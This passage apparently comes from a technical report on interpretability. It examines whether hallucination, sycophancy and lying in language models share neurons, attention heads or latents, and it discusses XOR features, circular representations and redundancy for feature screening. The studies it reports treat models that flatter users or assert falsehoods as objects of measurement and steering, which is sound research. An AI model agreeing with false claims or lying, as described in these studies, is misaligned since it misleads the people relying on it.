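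Splitting the data by language, topic or prompt style would be more informative than splitting it at random. The "living room" latent that failed on French text would then have a high correlation in the English split and a low one in the French split, which would lower its score. However, the current formula takes absolute values first, so a latent with a correlation of 0.3 in half of the splits and −0.3 in the other half counts as perfectly stable and scores 0.3. The formula should instead subtract the standard deviation of the signed correlations from the absolute value of their mean, which gives this latent a score of −0.3.

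Das and colleagues did not test the score separately from the rest of their method. A learned controller that adjusted the selected latents reduced errors in the robots' formation from 0.280 to 0.086. When the controller instead adjusted all 30 activations in the layer directly, the error rose to 0.797. That comparison removes both the autoencoder and the selection, so it cannot show whether ranking by plain correlation would have worked just as well.

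## Whether hallucination, sycophancy and lying share components

Selecting features for several behaviours together makes sense only if the behaviours depend on mostly the same features. CorrSteer's latents for one benchmark sometimes improved results on another benchmark whose own selected latents were almost entirely different, so successful transfer is not enough to show that behaviours share features. Researchers have looked more directly for components shared by hallucination (confidently stating something false), sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and lying. All three can end in a false statement, so a common cause is plausible.

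### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer many TriviaQA questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 examples with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten wrong answers, none of which was a refusal. Another language model marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as a name.

They measured the contribution of neuron $j$ as $\|h_j\|/\|h\|$, where $h$ is the output of an MLP and $h_j$ is the part that comes from that neuron. They averaged this ratio over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty then learned to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else, including the rest of the same responses. The neurons with positive weights, called H-Neurons, made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons. Gemma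 3 4B had about 35 of them among its 348,160 neurons.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent on new answers, half of which were wrong. The second number in each cell is the accuracy of a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ (biomedical) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
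| Mistral 7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA but still detected hallucinations well on other questions, except that the one for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance on questions about things that don't exist. Classifiers using random neurons also beat chance almost everywhere, so information about hallucination extends well beyond the H-Neurons. The small number of H-Neurons depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which Gao and colleagues chose by weighing detection against the model's performance with those neurons switched off.

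They then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of over-compliance: answering questions with a false premise, following misleading text in the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it, and complying with harmful requests. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady. As the factor increased, Gemma 3 4B, for example, abandoned correct answers more often at first and then less often.

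The paper's main evidence for shared components is that scaling neurons selected for one behaviour changed four others. However, Gao and colleagues describe no scaling experiment with random neurons, and tripling the activations of any set of active neurons might weaken a model's refusals. They also did not select neurons separately for each kind of compliance, so the H-Neurons could be a small part of the support of each.

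### Re-tests on other questions

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar procedure on Gemma 3 4B for three datasets and selected 4 to 10 neurons for each. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

| Lists compared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, resampled | 0.47 |
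| BioASQ, resampled | 0.69 |
| Natural Questions, resampled | 0.45 |
| TriviaQA and BioASQ | 0.29 |
| TriviaQA and Natural Questions | 0.08 |
| BioASQ and Natural Questions | 0 |

Two random lists this short would almost never share a neuron, so even the single neuron common to TriviaQA and Natural Questions is statistically significant (p = 0.0001). Doing better than chance is therefore a very weak standard. Lists from different datasets overlap less than lists from resamples of the same dataset, although all three datasets test the same behaviour.

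Near-duplicate neurons may hide some of the sharing, as with CorrSteer's lists. The lasso tends to keep one of several near-duplicates more or less arbitrarily, and 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron outside the list. A classifier trained on Natural Questions had an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, although the two lists shared no neurons.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much worse transfer between six more varied domains. Across five models, the average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. Some of that drop probably reflects the tasks' formats. The domains included answering multiple-choice law questions, labelling the sentiment of financial news and detecting vulnerable code, and any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. Changing only the random seed also changed which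 neurons were selected, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467 between seeds.

The re-tests found little causal effect on hallucination itself. When Vaddi and Vaddi set the neurons to zero, the hallucination rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. When Cavus and colleagues switched off nine neurons, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with a fall to 48.2% when they switched off random neurons in the same layers. They counted refusals as wrong, so fewer hallucinations should have raised accuracy unless the model also refused more often. Neither study repeated the four compliance tests, so the effects that Gao and colleagues reported on those tests still lack a control.

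### Attention heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads separately for each behaviour and compared the rankings in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The sycophancy prompts stated a belief about the answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct. The prompts for what the paper calls factual lying asked whether a statement was true or false. Each task used 200 pairs of prompts, and each pair had one prompt with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The two tasks used different questions.

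A head's importance is

$$w = \left\|W_O(\bar v^{+} - \bar v^{-})\right\|,$$

where $\bar v^{+}$ and $\bar v^{-}$ are its average outputs on prompts with wrong and right answers, and $W_O$ is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. This resembles SIS without rescaling, because it scores each head separately by a difference in means.

Pandey compared the top $K = \lceil\sqrt N\rceil$ heads from each ranking, where $N$ is the number of heads in the model. Two random lists of this length would share about one head, but the actual lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. Because the overlap might arise from important heads clustering in certain layers, Pandey also shuffled heads within each layer in eight models. The overlap remained far above chance in all eight.

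Several control comparisons for Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, are more informative than chance.

| Rankings compared | Shared heads out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Random lists | about 1 |
| Sycophancy and question answering without a judgement of correctness | 5 |
| Sycophancy and instructed lying | 6 |
| Sycophancy and factual lying | 13 |
| Factual lying on two question collections | 14 |
| Sycophancy on two question collections | 15 |

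Sycophancy and factual lying share almost as many heads as either task shares with itself on new questions. But both rankings compare prompts containing a wrong answer with prompts containing a right one, regardless of whether the model then agrees or lies. The 13 shared heads are therefore good evidence that the model distinguishes wrong answers from right ones in a similar way in both tasks, but they don't show that sycophancy and lying have the same causes.

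Instructed lying is closer to actual lying, because the prompt tells the model to assert a falsehood. In Gemma 2 2B, it shares only 6 heads with sycophancy, about as many as sycophancy shares with question answering that involves no judgement of correctness. Across seven models, the shared fraction ranged from 25% to 74%, with a median of 36%. Some of this overlap may come from the wording, since the lying prompts described a dishonest assistant and the comparison prompts described an honest one.

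### What changing the heads did

The 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B ranked high for both tasks, but setting them to zero raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% and barely changed accuracy on true-or-false questions, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads reduced sycophancy by 61 points. Accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing, so a loss of knowledge would hardly have shown up.

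Other interventions provide stronger evidence of a causal role in both tasks. In path patching, researchers copy activations from one prompt into another along a single connection between components and measure how the output changes. Across 275 connections in Gemma 2 2B, the effects for sycophancy and factual lying had a correlation of 0.993. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.988 to 0.995 across three tasks, including instructed lying. A few very strong connections can produce correlations this high, but at least those connections seem to be the same across tasks. When the shared heads are missing, perhaps other heads can replace them for true-or-false questions.

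The result also depends on how the heads are ranked. When Pandey ranked them by the effect of patching each one, sycophancy and factual lying shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. When Pandey ranked the Llama heads by the size of their outputs, the lists for the two behaviours shared 21 of 32 heads.

Some interventions had no clear effect. Replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama 3.1 70B with their averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Pandey attributes the lack of a clear effect to redundancy in large models. Removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 points. In Mistral 7B, zeroing the shared heads changed the output only 1.5 times as much as zeroing random heads with equally large output weights.

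Llama 3.3, Meta's later version of the 70B model, has the same pretrained weights but different further training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 of 72. This makes sense if the rankings reflect whether the model detects a falsehood, since training can change how it responds to one.

### Agreement and praise have different directions

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguished sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim, from genuine agreement with a true claim and from exaggerated praise of the user. They took questions from simple arithmetic and eight collections of facts, and kept only those the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so its agreement with a false claim could not be due to ignorance.

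The direction for each behaviour was the average activation on responses with it minus the average on responses without it. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of 0.99, and almost perpendicular by layer 25, with a cosine of 0.07. From layer 30, they became somewhat more similar again. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2 in every layer.

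Steering with these directions seemed very selective. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest change in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective for praise in Llama 3.1 8B, where the corresponding changes were 38.8 and 7.9 points.

For the two kinds of agreement, though, this result was almost guaranteed. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones. A single direction for agreement in general would have looked just as selective, because strengthening it could only increase agreement with false claims and weakening it could only reduce agreement with true ones.

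A test on questions about common misconceptions avoids this problem, since the unsteered model repeated the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered that rate by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Adding the genuine direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. These effects are small, but they are better evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement can be steered separately.

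Perpendicular directions can still consist of the same components. Suppose the activations depend on two perpendicular vectors, $a$ for whether the response agrees and $t$ for whether the claim is true, and that all four combinations are equally common. The direction for genuine agreement is then proportional to $a+t$, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to $a-t$, and their cosine is

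$$\frac{\|a\|^2-\|t\|^2}{\|a\|^2+\|t\|^2}.$$

$t$ is about 7% as long as $a$ when the cosine is 0.99, and about 93% as long when the cosine is 0.07. So the two directions could diverge simply because the signal for the claim's truth grows, which would fit Pandey's evidence that models register false claims.

If one latent represents $a$ and another represents $t$, both kinds of agreement depend on both latents. Their targets have the same form as $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, the pair for which joint selection worked best in the earlier SOMP example. So separable directions are not a reason to avoid pooling.

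### Overlap depends on the component and the prompt

An attention head writes a whole vector, so it can contribute to two behaviours in unrelated ways. Pandey ranked heads in five models for agreement with opinions that have no correct answer, and these heads overlapped with those for sycophancy and factual lying far more than expected by chance. Yet the direction for opinions was almost perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.14. For sycophancy and factual lying, the average cosine between a head's two contributions ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across models, though some heads had negative cosines.

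Shared heads would justify pooling when choosing heads but not when choosing latents, because the latents that describe a head's output may differ between behaviours. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy and factual lying shared 41 of their top 100 latents, but sycophancy also shared 24 with classifying film reviews as positive or negative. More than half of the apparent overlap may therefore come from latents for judging statements of any kind.

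Prompt format can also create or hide overlap. Pandey attributes an earlier finding of limited overlap between sycophancy and truth to differences in format. Format can also strongly affect the behaviour itself. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026), Llama 3 8B agreed with both sides of certain questions, such as whether cats or dogs are better, 93% of the time when the prompt described a chat between friends, 5% with a neutral prompt, and 2% when asked for an expert's assessment. Features selected with the chat prompt might be related more to friendly conversation than to sycophancy.

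Buchan also compared the activations for sycophantic agreement with those for agreement with facts. Their main directions of variation had a similarity of 0.153, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.317 for random splits of the same responses. Random splits are a good baseline, but the sycophantic items were mostly about personal preferences, so the difference might come from the topics. A single steering direction reduced sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with facts by 14%.

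Other work also finds several kinds of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three kinds that produced similar text. A classifier given only the text identified the kind correctly in 57.8% of cases, but a linear readout of the activations separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onward. The three kinds also relied on different attention circuitry.

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a probe for sycophancy to select about 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B, then retrained those neurons. The share of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. The training, rather than the choice of neurons, may have caused the rise. Either way, a list of neurons selected for sycophancy as a single behaviour can be a poor guide to some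 of its forms.

### Estimating overlap before pooling

The hallucination re-tests suggest comparing the overlap between two behaviours with the overlap between two halves of the data for a single behaviour.

1. Score what the model does, such as whether it agrees, and not only what the prompt contains. Use at least two prompt formats for every behaviour.
2. Merge near-duplicate features, so that two lists don't appear different because each contains a different copy.
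3. Split the prompts for each behaviour into two halves with different questions and, if possible, different formats. Rank the features separately in each half and keep the top $d$.
4. Count the features shared by the two halves of each behaviour, and average the counts for halves of different behaviours.
5. Do the same with an unrelated behaviour to find out how many features turn up in almost any list.
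6. Repeat with many random splits, and pool only if the overlap between behaviours is consistently close to the overlap within them.

The overlap within a behaviour is usually incomplete because screening misses some relevant features. Suppose two behaviours each have $s$ relevant features and share a fraction $\alpha$ of them. If screening finds each relevant feature in half of the data with probability $q_A$ for one behaviour and $q_B$ for the other, then two halves of A share about $sq_A^2$ features, two halves of B share $sq_B^2$, and a half of A shares $\alpha sq_Aq_B$ with a half of B. With $G$ general-purpose features that appear in every list, this gives

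$$\alpha \approx \frac{C-G}{\sqrt{(W_A-G)(W_B-G)}},$$

where $C$ is the overlap between behaviours and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the overlaps within them. Psychologists make a similar correction when they correlate two unreliable tests. The estimate will be too low if a shared feature is strong in one behaviour and weak in the other, because screening will often find it in only one.

Pandey's counts allow a rough version of this calculation. With two question collections compared within each task and $G$ set to zero, the estimate for sycophancy and factual lying in Gemma 2 2B is $13/\sqrt{15\times14}\approx0.90$. In Llama 3.3 70B, the lists shared 51 of 72 heads between tasks, and 61 and 57 within them, which gives 0.86. If five of Gemma's 15 heads are general-purpose, as the control suggests, its estimate falls to 0.84. These two tasks therefore pass the test easily, though both measure the response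 to a false statement.

### An invented example

All numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 4,000 prompts for each of three behaviours: agreeing with false claims, lying on instruction and praising the user. The researcher splits each set into two halves of 2,000 prompts and keeps the top 200 of 425,984 latents from each half. The table shows the average number of latents that two lists share. The diagonal shows the overlap between the two halves of the same behaviour.

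| | Agreement | Lying | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 120 | 80 | 30 |
| Lying | 80 | 84 | 28 |
| Praise | 30 | 28 | 120 |

Two random lists would share 0.09 latents on average, so even the 30 shared by agreement and praise are over 300 times what chance would give. But each behaviour also shares about 20 latents with an unrelated task, classifying film reviews. Subtracting these gives

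$$\alpha_{\text{agreement, lying}} \approx \frac{80-20}{\sqrt{(120-20)(84-20)}} = 0.75, \qquad \alpha_{\text{agreement, praise}} \approx \frac{30-20}{\sqrt{(120-20)(120-20)}} = 0.10 .$$

The estimate for lying and praise is also 0.10, so the researcher should select latents for praise separately. Pooling agreement and lying is reasonable, though their estimated overlap is only slightly above the two-thirds that one joint method needs in theory. The researcher should check on new prompts whether the joint list predicts both behaviours at least as well as separate lists of the same length. Pooling would probably improve prediction more for lying than for agreement, because results from the two halves of the lying data match less closely.

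Now suppose that all the agreement and lying prompts had ended with the same question, "Is that correct?". The researcher rewrites half of the lying prompts without it and repeats the comparison. The two halves of the lying prompts now differ in format and share 70 latents instead of 84, and the rewritten half shares only 35 with agreement. The estimate falls to $15/\sqrt{100\times50}\approx0.21$. Most of the apparent sharing therefore depended on the closing question, so the researcher should select latents for the two behaviours separately.

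## Features that matter but show no signal alone

In Fan and Lv's example of cancellation, $X_4$ had no marginal correlation with the outcome but had a large coefficient in a linear regression that included the other important columns. Because a neural network is nonlinear, a feature can affect its behaviour even when such a regression gives the feature a coefficient of zero. This happens when features matter only in combination, or when a concept lies along a curve in activation space. Redundancy causes a similar problem when researchers rank components by the effect of removing them one at a time.

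### Two features that matter only together

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent variables that are each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half, and let $y = x_1x_2$. When $x_1 = 1$, $y$ equals $x_2$ and is $+1$ half of the time. When $x_1 = -1$, $y$ equals $-x_2$ and is also $+1$ half of the time. Hence

$$P(y=1\mid x_1=1) = P(y=1\mid x_1=-1) = \tfrac12 ,$$

so $y$ is independent of $x_1$ and, by the same argument, of $x_2$. Any score that compares a single column with $y$, including correlation and mutual information, is zero apart from chance. A linear regression on both columns finds nothing either, because all the covariances are zero. Its best prediction is a constant, although the two columns together determine $y$ exactly.

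This combination is the exclusive or (XOR), since $y$ records whether the two variables differ. Negation produces it in ordinary language. The truth of a statement such as "Oslo is not in Venezuela" depends on whether the city is in the country and whether the statement contains "not".

| | City is in the country | City is not in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence without "not" | True | False |
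| Sentence with "not" | False | True |

If a prompt set contains equal numbers of each kind of statement, neither a latent for "not" nor a latent for a matching city and country correlates with truth. Researchers often balance their prompts this way to avoid spurious correlations. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), for example, uses each fact in all four forms to study the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

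Screening can detect most combinations of two features. Ten functions of two yes-or-no variables depend on both, and eight of these are variants of "and" or "or". With balanced, independent inputs, those eight have a correlation of 0.58 or −0.58 with each input, while the other two, XOR and its opposite, correlate with neither. So if a model refuses only requests that are both harmful and detailed, screening can find the latents for both properties.

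Screening is also fairly unlikely to miss rare features. If two independent latents are each active on 0.26% of prompts, they are almost never active together, so their XOR (exactly one is active) is nearly the same as their OR (at least one is active). Each latent then has a correlation of about 0.7 with the XOR. The risk is greater for features present in roughly half of the prompts, such as negation in a balanced set, and for neurons that are often active.

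### The cost of searching for combinations

The product $y$ of $k$ such variables is their parity, which shows whether the number of $-1$s is even or odd. If the values of any $k-1$ of them are fixed, $y$ equals the remaining variable or its negative, so it is still $+1$ half of the time. Any $k-1$ of the variables together therefore give no information about $y$, and testing every pair will miss a parity of three.

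With 425,984 latents there are about $9\times10^{10}$ pairs. Correlating every pair's product with a score over 4,000 prompts takes about 360 trillion multiplications, which is roughly 50 times as many as HOLP needs but feasible on modern hardware. Doing the same for the $1.3\times10^{16}$ triples would take about 140,000 times as many multiplications as for the pairs.

The largest chance correlation grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. If the products behaved like independent noise, it would be about 0.11 for pairs and 0.13 for triples, compared with 0.075 for single latents. So 4,000 prompts are enough data to identify a strong three-way combination, and the main obstacle is the computation needed to find it.

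A theorem about the statistical query model rules out most shortcuts for finding such features. In this model, which Michael Kearns introduced, a learner has no access to individual examples. It obtains only averages of functions of the inputs and the outcome, each accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. Marginal correlations are such averages. With 4,000 prompts, sampling error alone makes $\tau$ about $1/\sqrt{4{,}000}\approx0.016$.

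The argument relies on the fact that the parities of two different sets of balanced, independent variables are uncorrelated. If a query takes values between $-1$ and $1$, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so it can have a correlation above $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ of them. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the resulting bound for $T$ queries about parities of $k$ out of $p$ variables:

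$$\frac{T}{\tau^2} \ge c\,p^k .$$

With 4,000 prompts, the search would take about 23 million queries for pairs and 3 trillion for triples, ignoring constants. Gradient descent is subject to the same bound when its gradients are not accurate enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the argument about squared correlations covers only correlational queries, and that the full theorem extends it to all statistical queries. *Quantum statistical query learning* (2020) cites Kearns's original paper for the result that the number of queries grows exponentially with $p$ if the size of the parity is unknown.

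A learner that uses individual examples can do better. If the labels contain no errors, each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system once there are about as many independent equations as variables. However, Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that a learner of arbitrary parities over $p$ variables needs exponentially many examples if it has less than $p^2/25$ bits of memory. For 425,984 variables, this threshold is only 0.9 gigabytes, but that is still far more than the three running sums per latent that CorrSteer keeps.

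Errors in the labels spoil elimination because adding equations also combines their errors. If each equation is wrong 10% of the time, the sum of 20 equations is right only 50.6% of the time. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, gives the best-known general remedy, an algorithm that takes slightly less than exponential time. For small $k$, *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-Noise (extended Abstract)* improves on earlier methods if the error rate is between $k/p$ and $\sqrt{k/p}$. For pairs of latents, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.2%, and behaviour scores are rarely that accurate.

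The bound on statistical queries is a theorem, but researchers assume without proof that no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn noisy parities. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption a foundation of cryptography, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) bases a new hardness result on it. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026) describes the variant in which each equation involves only $k$ variables as strongly hard.

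A related assumption has recently become weaker. According to Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*, Anthropic has found a new way to solve a lattice problem related to two forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* that experts see no immediate risk to the public. Many lattice schemes also depend on the difficulty of solving linear equations with errors, so there is reason for some caution about noisy parity too. The screening methods in this report are unaffected because they work with averages.

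### Unbalanced data reveal part of the combination

Exact independence requires exact balance, which real prompts seldom have. Suppose that $x_1$ is $+1$ in 60% of cases and that $x_2$ is still balanced. Then

$$\mathrm{cov}(x_2, y) = E[x_1x_2^2] - E[x_2]\,E[y] = E[x_1] = 0.6-0.4 = 0.2 .$$

Since $x_2$ and $y$ both have variance 1, their correlation is also 0.2, which easily outranks the noise with 4,000 prompts. $x_2$ would stand out even if $x_1$ were $+1$ in only 54% of cases.

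This is a good but partial reply to the claim that XOR makes screening hopeless. The imbalance in $x_1$ makes $x_2$ correlate with $y$, but $x_1$ is still independent of $y$ because $x_2$ is balanced. The signal also weakens quickly as more variables are involved. In a parity of three variables that are each $+1$ in 60% of cases, each variable has a correlation of only about $0.2\times0.2=0.04$ with $y$, which is too low to make a shortlist of 482.

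If the researcher can guess one of the variables, it is better to rank the latents separately for each value of that variable. For example, the latent for a matching city and country perfectly predicts truth among statements without "not" and falsehood among statements with "not".

### Whether language models store the combination

Screening doesn't need to test pairs of features if the model has already computed their XOR and one column contains the result. Marks (2024) tested whether models compute such XORs in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. The dataset contained true and false statements about cities, with and without "not", each prefixed with "Alice:" or "Bob:". A linear probe on the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B detected with almost perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for that combination.

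Marks then shuffled the model's weights. The probe could still detect "Alice" and "not" but no longer did better than 75% on their XOR. A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether at least one is present, since this matches XOR in three of the four equally common cases. The higher accuracy before shuffling therefore depends on something the model learned in training.

The comments on the post describe less successful attempts to repeat the experiment in other models. One commenter combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes detected each feature with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on the XOR. Others found that probes on Pythia-70M, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. Language models therefore represent some XORs linearly, but the evidence is too mixed to assume that they do so for any given pair of features.

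An XOR may also be readable as a by-product of other computations. For instance, the activations for "Alice" may change slightly when "not" is present, and a probe could use the difference. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which a linear readout can recover both the inputs and their XOR. The published readout weights are about 2.4 times as large for the XOR as for a single input, so the XOR causes less variation in the activations.

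Screening can miss a signal spread weakly across thousands of activations because it ranks each column separately. A probe can still detect that signal by combining the activations. A sparse autoencoder may also never learn a latent for a direction that varies little, because ignoring it hardly increases the reconstruction error.

Some combinations of features seem not to be stored in a form that a linear probe can read well. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) compared linear probes with probes that can also multiply two linear readouts. On a task that required comparing two tokens, adding multiplication raised the AUC by 17 to 20 percentage points across Pythia models of different sizes. The activations evidently contained the information needed for the comparison, but a linear readout could not combine it well.

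Researchers can use the balanced design in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* to check for a stored combination before screening for truth or any other behaviour that depends on negation. Suppose the activations contain $+u$ if the city and country match and $-u$ if they don't, and $+w$ if the statement is true and $-w$ if it is false. The difference between true and false statements is then $2(w+u)$ without "not" and $2(w-u)$ with it. Adding the two differences gives $4w$, which is zero if the model has stored only whether the city and country match and whether the statement contains "not", but not the combination of the two.

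### Concepts that lie on a circle

The weekday circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B are the standard example of a concept that is not a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as needing several dimensions if no shift and rotation can split it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for each breed of dog.

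"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looks for multi-dimensional features by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 small, days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the correct order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

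A position on a circle has two coordinates, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Suppose the behaviour score is $\cos2\theta$, which peaks twice per turn. With the months on the circle and December at $\theta=0$, this roughly describes how unequal day and night are: very unequal in December and June, and about equal in March and September. If all angles are equally common,

$$E[\cos\theta\cos2\theta] = \tfrac12E[\cos\theta+\cos3\theta] = 0, \qquad E[\sin\theta\cos2\theta] = \tfrac12E[\sin3\theta-\sin\theta] = 0 .$$

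All three functions also have mean zero, so both correlations are zero. The same is true of twelve equally common months or seven equally common days. Rotating the coordinates still gives zero correlation, because every other direction in the plane is a weighted sum of these two.

Unlike XOR, this relationship involves only one coordinate, since $\cos2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta-1$. A score that detects curved relationships could therefore find it from $\cos\theta$ alone.

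Using autoencoder latents can remove the problem. Two latents that span the circle would both have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expect an autoencoder to learn many latents that each cover part of the circle. If there is one on-off latent per month and each prompt mentions one month, the latents for December and June have a correlation of 0.43 with $\cos2\theta$, those for March and September have −0.43, and the other eight have 0.21 or −0.21. With 4,000 prompts, all twelve would rank above the noise. Splitting the concept helps here because a sum of columns can then describe the curved relationship, although splitting usually weakens screening.

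Later work suggests these circles may not be fully continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. In layers near the output, the change was smoother.

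They also tested whether the gaps between days represent times of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested. Mentioning a time shifted the activations by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them by similar amounts. Moving the activations part of the way towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. In 32,799 excerpts of ordinary text, the activations clustered around the seven days, and the gaps were empty.

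Seven points on a circle still give zero correlations for the coordinates. But if the only states are the seven days, seven on-off columns are enough to express any function of the day as a weighted sum. It is less clear whether this applies to other curved representations. Gupta and colleagues cite work on numbers, colours and places, and a finding that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its computation.

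### Components that stand in for one another

Correlation finds redundant features easily, since two copies of a useful column both rank high, but ranking components by intervention can miss them. Suppose the output is $\max(a,b)$ and both components equal 1. Setting only one to zero leaves the output at 1, while setting both to zero changes it to 0. A researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

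Researchers first described this in GPT-2 small, where "backup heads" take over when the attention heads that normally do a task are switched off. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour between whole layers during factual recall, where removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. The paper warns that ranking components by the total effect of removing them does not fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer.

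In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using general text instead of one task. Later components usually made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. If a head adds 2 to the right answer's score and removing it causes other components to add 1.5 more, the measured effect is 0.5, a quarter of the head's own contribution.

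Researchers have identified two mechanisms of self-repair, in which a model partly compensates for a removed attention head. First, removing a head can shorten the residual stream vector, and the rescaling step before the output then enlarges everything that remains. Second, a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's contribution cancel less when the head is absent. Neither mechanism requires a second component that does the same job, so self-repair alone is not evidence of a duplicate.

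Removing components in pairs would expose simple redundancy. The 208 heads of Gemma 2 2B form 21,528 pairs, which is manageable on a modest number of prompts. Testing all pairs of 425,984 latents is infeasible, since every pair would need its own runs of the model.

### Attribution patching as a screen

Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on a contrasting prompt. The number of runs grows with the number of components, so Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*\*, studied a faster approximation called attribution patching. If $a$ is the component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the contrasting one and $L$ the output measure, the estimate is

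$$\hat I = (a'-a)^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. The researcher then actually patches only the components with the largest estimates. Like SIS, this procedure uses a quick score to choose which candidates get a slower test, so the errors to worry about are again false negatives, which here are important components with small estimates.

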